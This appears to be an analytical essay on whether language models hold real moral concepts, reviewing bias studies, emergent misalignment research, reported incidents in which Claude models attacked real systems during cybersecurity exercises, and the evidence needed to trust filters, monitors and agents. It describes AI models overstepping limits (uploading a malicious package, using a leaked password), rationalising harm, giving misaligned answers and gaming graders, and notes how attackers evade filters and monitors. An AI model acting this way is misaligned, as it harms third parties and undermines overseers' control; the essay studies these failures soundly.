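*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, by Huang (2026), examines what a "yes" consists of. It is a word, it has a place in the printed list of options, and it expresses a verdict, and a model may be drawn to any of these. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a model endorses a course of action when "yes" would endorse it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" would. Then

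$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

measure the model's opinion and its bias. A model that says "no" 90% of the time, both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it opposes, has $p_+ = 0.1$ and $p_- = 0.9$. Its bias is $-0.8$ and its opinion 0. A model that endorses the action 90% of the time in both forms has an opinion of 0.8 and no bias.

Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials, varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a bias of $-0.91$, made up of a pull of $-0.70$ towards the word "no" and $-0.21$ towards the option printed last. With "no" printed first, the two would partly cancel and leave $-0.49$. GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias of only $-0.08$ when the options were labelled "yes" and "no". A simple test with reversed questions would have missed its pull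 of $+0.42$ towards whichever option affirmed the statement, which appeared when neutral labels such as A and B were used instead.

The models also rated each course of action on numerical scales and, separately, stated a decision in their own words, which another model classified. The two methods agreed well, with a median correlation of 0.87. So these models do have fairly stable opinions about the dilemmas, but the yes-no format hides them, much as drawing a grid hid some correct rules in ConceptARC. The main comparison used only 18 dilemmas, so the finding may not extend to other moral questions. A stable opinion could also rest on either a principle or a strong association, and these results don't show which.

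Retelling a story in a different form changes models' moral verdicts more often than small edits do. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote accounts of 2,939 quarrels from the Reddit forum and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. Removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about the rate expected from asking the models the same question again. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports similar consistency in five newer models, which gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. But 24.3% of the verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon.

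Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a sensible listener discounts what people say in their own favour and has less reason to do so when someone else tells the story. The effect of the instructions is harder to justify. The researchers presented the task in three ways, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, and the verdict stayed the same across all three for only 35.7% of model-story pairs. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

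Training a model to be more consistent does not necessarily improve its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on moral arguments that it scored itself reduced how often it changed its verdict when the options were reversed, from 14.3% of cases to 6.6%. Another test presented the same quarrel from each side in turn. After training, the model sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, only slightly less than the 45.3% before.

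### The facsimile problem

A model could pass every test of rewording by reproducing the answers that people usually give. In a 2026 roadmap for testing moral competence, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Vygotsky saw the same difficulty in children's use of adult words. Testing is also difficult, the researchers add, because moral decisions depend on many considerations whose weight varies with the context, and because people across the world disagree about morality. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, society needs an answer to these problems before it relies on a model to allocate organ transplants.

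The roadmap proposes combining adversarial tests, which are designed to make an imitation fail, with confirmatory tests, which are designed to find positive evidence of competence. Suppose a man takes an unconscious stranger's wallet from her pocket to look for a card that lists her allergies. A model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn him because this looks like theft, so the story could serve as an adversarial test. A confirmatory test could change one relevant fact at a time. The man might find the card and keep a banknote as well, or the stranger might be awake and tell him to stop. A competent model should change its verdict when these facts change, give the right reasons, and ignore irrelevant details such as the colour of the wallet.

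Such tests, like HANS and the shuffled alphabets, can be weakened if later models train on the published examples. They also require someone to decide which facts are relevant. This is fairly easy for theft, but people who disagree about assisted dying often disagree about which of them matter. In disputed cases, a test can check whether a model applies its stated reasons consistently, but not whether the reasons are right.

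*MoReBench* (2025) partly addresses this by scoring a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdict, so a model gets credit for noticing the relevant considerations even if reasonable people would weigh them differently. But written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what produced a verdict, as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 showed. In Stanford's *Moral evaluations* class slides, a student asks whether people could prove their own competence by the same standard. That question also applies to the roadmap's tests, and giving people the wallet story and its variants would begin to answer it.

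### Training on one kind of bad behaviour

Researchers can change one part of a category and see what else changes, rather than test the finished category. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, meaning they went against what developers and users want. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

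In a control experiment, the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model misaligned elsewhere, so the misalignment depended on the reason for supplying the code as well as the code itself.

One reading is that the model has a broad, connected category of good and bad. Training taught it to do one bad thing, and the change spread to others because insecure code, cruelty and dangerous advice all fall under "bad". Hanfmann and Kasanin looked for this kind of spread through a whole category in the block test. On this reading, emergent misalignment is alarming, but it is also good evidence that the model has a real concept.

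Alternatively, the model may associate behaviour with kinds of character. In its training text, people who secretly sabotage code are probably often malicious in other ways too, so learning to write like a saboteur would make the model write maliciously in general. The links would then resemble those of a family name or a complex. Another 2025 study, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, supports this reading. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a feature that became more active after such training. In ordinary text, it responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it a "toxic persona". Feature names can mislead, but the researchers also tested the feature's effect on behaviour. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored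 good behaviour.

The control with the computer-security class does not distinguish between the two readings, because a teacher's request makes the code harmless and also changes what sort of person would supply it. The work on cheating that Højmark and colleagues review does not distinguish between them either. Rewarding models for cheating on tasks made them misaligned in other situations, and training prompts that presented the cheating as wanted partly prevented this.

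Tests that separate wrongdoing from villainy would give better evidence. Researchers could train one model on harm that kind people do by mistake, such as passing on outdated medical advice, and another on a villain's manner of speech without any harmful content. The harmful advice should cause more bad behavior in other contexts if models have a connected category of bad acts, while the villain's manner should cause more if they have associations between characters. Betley and colleagues ran an experiment close to the second case, in which they trained a model to continue lists of numbers with ones that have sinister associations, such as 666. The model later gave misaligned answers to questions whose format resembled the training examples. Association explains this result better, because the numbers themselves are harmless.

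Even so, the model could have both this association and a concept of wrongdoing. People also associate wickedness with certain manners, and their concept of wrongdoing can overrule that association. The experiments show that something links these behaviours in the model, but they do not test whether the model can disregard the villain's manner and judge the act.

### Attacks on real systems

The experiments described so far took place in settings that researchers had arranged. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models accidentally broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to obtain secret information from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

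In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password, which the model then used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought that Claude had attacked real targets because the model mistook them for part of the exercise. The company withdrew that explanation as too simple in its September assessment. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.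 It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

The comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because researchers asked the separate copies whether the evidence was real, but nobody asked the original model during the incident. The original model had also been told that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, while the copies saw the evidence without that instruction. That reason should still have weakened as evidence to the contrary accumulated over nearly 1,900 actions.

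The attack has at least three possible explanations. Mythos 5 might lack a category of harm that covers strangers' computers. It might have such a category but have believed that no strangers were involved. Or it might have recognized the harm and carried on. All three would have led to the same upload, so we cannot tell from the incident whether the model lacked the concept or disregarded it.

The model's reasoning is evidence against the first explanation. Early on, it noted that an upload to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real software users, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. But a model can produce the right sentence about harm without using the category to choose its actions, just as Vygotsky's pupils could repeat a definition.

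Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the incident with changed evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued at about the same rate, in roughly 45% of replays. When one line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is some evidence that the steady rate in the earlier replays did not reflect disregard. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but 40% if it came three turns earlier.

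A person who understands harm but badly wants to finish a task might behave this way, seizing on any remaining doubt. A system might also do so if its category of real harm is a complex, tied to explicit statements and recent reminders but not to evidence from which it would have to infer that real people are affected. The replays make it unlikely that the model lacks the concept entirely, but they leave both explanations open. Anthropic's tools for translating internal activity into text suggested that the surroundings were real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described them as simulated. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools' output is sometimes fabricated.

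The other incidents don't all have the same explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its mistake seems to have been about whether it had permission. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name, as if it were applying a concept of harm. But in replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

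Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so a model with a good concept of harm might have done the same.

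## What a look-alike category would mean for trust

A look-alike category can go for years without doing any harm. A child who picks out triangles by eye still picks out triangles. The case for worry about AI systems rests on what they may do with their categories, and it has four steps:

1. Training settles what belongs in a category only for cases like those in the training data.
2. Capable systems act in new cases, and their search for the highest-scoring option leads them towards extreme ones.
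3. In new and extreme cases, the look-alike and the intended category give different answers.
4. A system with a look-alike category of harm could therefore do serious damage, and its earlier good behaviour would have given no warning.

The first step repeats the two-rule argument. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several ways a model that did well in training might act unsafely afterward: the inputs may change, an attacker may write the worst possible prompt, or human oversight may fail.

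A small calculation shows why searching matters. Suppose that one plan in a thousand would be a disaster, but that the look-alike rates these plans above all the good ones. Someone who picks a plan at random will hardly ever choose a disaster. A system that compares 1,000 plans and takes the highest-rated will choose one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%,$$

and with 10,000 plans the probability is over 99.99%. Better search makes rare exceptions more important.

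The third step is the weakest. The two categories can give different answers in new cases, but a look-alike might differ only in harmless ways, or be too cautious. The model may also have the intended category.

### Early versions of the argument

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers first build machines that recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then use what these machines learned as the basic values of more intelligent ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* called this contradictory, because a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face.

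In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart doesn't settle whether both count as smiles. There are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled pictures is consistent with a vast number of these divisions, and which one a machine learns depends on how it generalizes.

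The number alone proves little, because it applies to every learner, and children learn what a smile is from far fewer pictures. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that where such words apply depends on our other values, often in ways we notice only when a new case comes up. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American patient whose life support was bitterly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off that support was murder. Nobody then was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have influenced how anyone labelled the pictures.

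Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that has exactly the right category of human smiles and wires people's faces into permanent smiles. A better grasp of "smile" would not prevent this, because the mistake was to make smiles the goal. Some of the danger in his examples therefore does not come from look-alike categories.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper*, Kaj Sotala's 2015 paper accepts that nobody can formally define "well-being" or "rights" and suggests, as a remedy, building AI that forms concepts by criteria similar to the brain's. One of the posts collected in Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2019) considers landownership. Before aeroplanes, nobody had to decide whether a landowner could forbid others from flying high over the land. The old concept didn't settle the question, so people worked out an answer from other things they valued, such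 as convenient travel. A system with different values could extend "ownership" differently without making a logical error.

A later version of the argument starts from the makeup of whoever is judging. Any good predictor might find the boundary of "electron", because it depends on the world, but the boundary of "easy to understand" depends on the mind that does the understanding, and a machine that never makes an effort may not apply any such category to itself. Much of what people value, such as comfort or control over their own lives, is more like ease in this respect. A machine could still learn these categories. A psychologist can learn what frightens six-year-olds without sharing their fears, and learning what people find painful would similarly help a model predict human writing. However, the model might learn this about people and still choose its own actions on other grounds.

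### When the people who label the cases make mistakes

*Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post from 2023, describes a problem that more labelled examples would not remove. People use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake will fool it. Training a network to predict what people say encourages it to learn that procedure, mistakes included, more than to learn what is really a tree. Asking the model for "actual" trees may not help, because it still has to interpret the word "actual". We could define real trees as the ones people would accept after studying enough biology, but they might never settle on a single answer, however much they studied.

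This seems too pessimistic for trees, because people also write about fakes after someone exposes them. To predict a news report about a plastic tree that fooled visitors, a model has to distinguish what the visitors believed from what the tree was.

The argument is more convincing for ratings. If a rater can't tell a finished program from one that only looks finished, both get the same score. Live feedback from a person has the same weakness. As the post's author tells a commenter, a system could cut down a tree and put a papier-mâché one in its place. The author grants another commenter that the human procedure may be good enough for a system that doesn't optimize very hard. The problem is most serious for systems far more capable than the people who rate them.

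### Do enough examples settle the meaning?

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) replies that we can now convey to a computer what our words mean and what we actually want, which nobody could do ten years ago. One reason to believe this is the range of uses in the training text. A language model has learned "harm" from novels, court judgments, medical advice and family quarrels, and a rule that fits all of them can differ from ours in fewer ways than one that fits a few thousand photographs.

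Experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game, support the idea that variety helps. The player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin, which in ordinary training is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin, trained networks often missed it and ran to the end of the level. This happened less often if the coin had sometimes appeared in random places during training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the network to find it anywhere.

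Training therefore doesn't have to cover every case, but it did have to vary the coin's position. The researchers knew this because they had seen what the network confused with the coin. A language model's training text varies in many ways, but it mostly describes harms that someone has already recognized.

This reply largely answers the worry about smiley faces. A current model can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, and was probably trained on *Magical Categories*. The reply answers the worry about actions less well, because a model can correctly call something deception and do it anyway, as o3 did when it broke its promise.

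### People manage with loose categories

People also understand moral words as loose families of cases. Few people could define "fair" in a way that covers their own judgements, yet we trust people with children, money and medicine.

The comparison is a good reason not to demand a definition from a network, but it doesn't justify the same degree of trust. Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* for a higher standard of proof for machines because we can assume less about them. Two people who talk about apples have usually held and eaten some, even if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one.

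A second copy of a model is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, and a company may run a million copies. By contrast, if two doctors each independently misjudge one case in a hundred, they will both misjudge the same case only once in 10,000. We also limit what we let people do on their own judgement. A bank clerk may approve a small loan but needs a colleague's signature for a large one. If we trust machines because we trust people, we should expect machines to need similar limits.

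### Growing into the concept

In Vygotsky's account, talking with adults helps a child turn a pseudoconcept into a concept. Perhaps a model's look-alike categories could develop in the same way.

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication, because agents with complex aims need to tell each other what they want in as much detail as the situation demands. This can work with children, whose parents have limited control over them but still pass on many of their values. However, LaCroix argues only that communication is necessary, not that it is enough.

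Conversation also usually leaves a chatbot's weights unchanged. Further training gave the small network that does clock arithmetic a general method, but it made o3 more sensitive to what its grader would reward. So a model's categories can improve with use and correction, but we can't assume they will.

### Aligning concepts before values

If a mismatch in concepts is dangerous, developers could try to remove it before they teach a system any values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this proposal in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants by watching what they do. Such programs usually assume that the person sees the situation as it is.

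In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and the program infers that she prefers it. Suppose the program watches her in three places. In one, she can walk straight to the bakery, and she does. In the other two, the building is in the way, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that when Alice knows she can reach both, she goes to her favourite 99% of the time. A program that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will be 99% sure that she prefers the restaurant.

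A better program also considers that she may not know, and starts by treating this as equally likely. If $B$ means that she prefers the bakery and $F$ that she prefers fast food, then

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{visits})}{P(F \mid \text{visits})} = \frac{\tfrac12(0.99 \cdot 0.01^2) + \tfrac12(0.99)}{\tfrac12(0.01 \cdot 0.99^2) + \tfrac12(0.01)} \approx 50.$$

The first term in each sum is for the case where she knows about the building, and the second is for the case where she doesn't. This program gives a 98% probability that she prefers the bakery.

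The researchers got the same pattern in simulated mazes. In the hard case, the program that inferred only what the walker wanted gave a wrong answer with high confidence, while the program that also inferred what the walker had noticed gave the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% judged the hard case correctly, and at least 98% did so for each of the other three. Their judgements correlated better with the second program's (0.97) than with the first's (0.76), but this comparison covers only four situations, and the instructions had told people that walkers might overlook the openings.

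Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the mistake can cost:

$$\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d,$$

where $R$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and $d$ measures how far the person's idea of what actions lead to differs from the truth. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the person is wrong about 5% of the outcomes, $d$ is 0.1 and the limit is $9R$. The most that anyone could earn is $10R$. A small difference in concepts can therefore allow a very large loss, although the formula doesn't predict how large the loss will usually be.

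The experiment supports the claim that a program can misread people's values if it ignores their concepts. But Alice's knowledge of the town was incomplete, while the program had a complete map and succeeded by inferring how she saw the town. With look-alike categories, the gap may be in the machine's knowledge instead. A program that could not represent unlocked buildings could not have inferred whether Alice knew about one.

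Putting concepts first is also easier for some words than for others. People can agree on what volume is, or where a bicycle lane runs, without agreeing on what is good. But what counts as "harmful" partly depends on values, as Yudkowsky argued, so developers can't finish that concept before starting on values.

Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, proposes that people learn some of the machine's concepts too. Kim's team extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and discarded the 96% that another program could not learn well enough. They showed grandmasters what AlphaZero would play in positions that illustrated the remaining ideas. The grandmasters improved on new positions, some of them significantly. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage, which human players very rarely do. Winning shows that an unfamiliar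 chess idea is good, but we would have no comparable way to tell whether a machine's unfamiliar idea of harm was wiser than ours or just wrong.

### Extending a value to new cases

Stuart Armstrong discussed his work on concept extrapolation with Filan (2022) in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Concept extrapolation means carrying a concept over to situations that its old definition does not settle. Armstrong and his colleagues have developed a method for this called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), which learns more than one rule that fits the training data and then searches for new cases where the rules disagree.

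*CoinRun* (2023) reports a test of ACE on the coin game. An ordinary network got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the ordinary network's successes were probably accidental. The ACE network kept learning in the new levels without any reward, and needed only one extra bit of information to choose between two possible goals. It then turned back for a coin where the ordinary network stayed stuck. A more cautious version pursued the average of the two goals without the extra bit. That works if the player can both collect the coin and run to the end, but it helps little if one rule forbids what the other requires.

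The game is an extreme case, because during training the coin was always at the end of the level. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls such an overlap a complete spurious correlation. The labelled examples can't distinguish the rules, so methods like ACE also use new, unlabelled examples. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACE matched or outperformed existing methods on tests of this kind.

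Such methods can be fragile. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by 20 percentage points on two standard image datasets. Learning more rules did not solve the problem.

In principle, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one rule from about a million ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576), but only if the right rule is among them and someone knows the answers. Anyone can say whether the coin was the goal, but people who knew all the facts still disagreed about Terri Schiavo. Observation can't settle such questions either. Biologists gave up the idea of a vital force because they could explain life better without it, but a system that we ask to prevent suffering must not give up the idea of suffering, even if it can explain things better without it.

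### A filter, a monitor and an agent

The evidence we need depends on what we want a system to do. A filter that blocks harmful requests only has to sort the requests it receives correctly, so a pseudoconcept would be good enough. Developers can justify relying on one by testing it on a random sample of real requests that people have carefully labelled, and by repeating the test as the requests change. If the filter catches all $n$ harmful requests in the sample, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about $3/n$ of harmful requests overall. To show with that confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, it would have to catch about 30,000 harmful requests without missing any. A high score on a public benchmark can't replace this test, because the benchmark may not resemble the requests the filter actually receives.

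Attackers can turn a rare case into a common one. Suppose a filter misses 1% of ordinary harmful requests but half of those written in an unusual style, and that one harmful request in a thousand uses that style. The filter then misses 1.05% of harmful requests overall. If attackers discover the style and use it for half of all harmful requests, the filter will miss 25.5%. Developers therefore also need results from skilled people who have tried to get past the filter.

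Trusting a monitor that reads internal activity requires stronger evidence, because the monitor is meant to catch cases where the output looks fine. It should detect kinds of deception it was not trained on, including deception that nobody told the model to attempt. Changing the activity it reads should also change what the model does. Several lie detectors were highly accurate on instructed lies but failed elsewhere, so that accuracy is not enough.

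A reading that makes sense to people is not enough either. Kim describes maps that are supposed to show which parts of a picture a network used. In 2018 Kim's team replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, and the maps looked virtually the same. Later work showed that a map could give part of a picture a score of zero even though the network's answer depended on that part. Developers can run the 2018 test on any monitor by randomizing the model's weights and checking that the readings change.

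Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is deceptive, and the monitor catches 90% of deceptive actions but also flags 1% of honest ones. Then fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Such a monitor is useful for deciding which actions people should examine. The absence of an alarm would not justify skipping other checks, because the 90% catch rate applies only to the kinds of deception the developers tested.

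Trusting an agent to act on its own judgement requires the strongest evidence, because the agent meets new cases, searches among many options, and may do something irreversible before anyone notices. The best evidence would come from unfamiliar situations in which a likely look-alike, such as "whatever the grader rewards", would lead to a different action than the intended category. The agent should choose the right action even when the wrong one would finish its task. It should apply a correction to related cases that nobody corrected, and ask for help when it can't tell which of two rules applies. Interventions should show that its category of harm affects what it does as well as what it writes.

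Neither good answers to moral dilemmas nor a long record of routine work would justify this kind of reliance. Claude Mythos 5 attacked the real PyPI even though it had written that such an attack would be unacceptable.

Experiments on moral categories have so far provided only some of the evidence needed to trust an agent. Developers can still give an agent authority over the kinds of cases they have tested, especially if people can undo its mistakes. An agent that has handled thousands of refunds well might decide small refunds alone, because a wrong one costs little and the company can correct it. The same record would not justify letting it allocate organ transplants, where one unforeseen exception could kill a patient.
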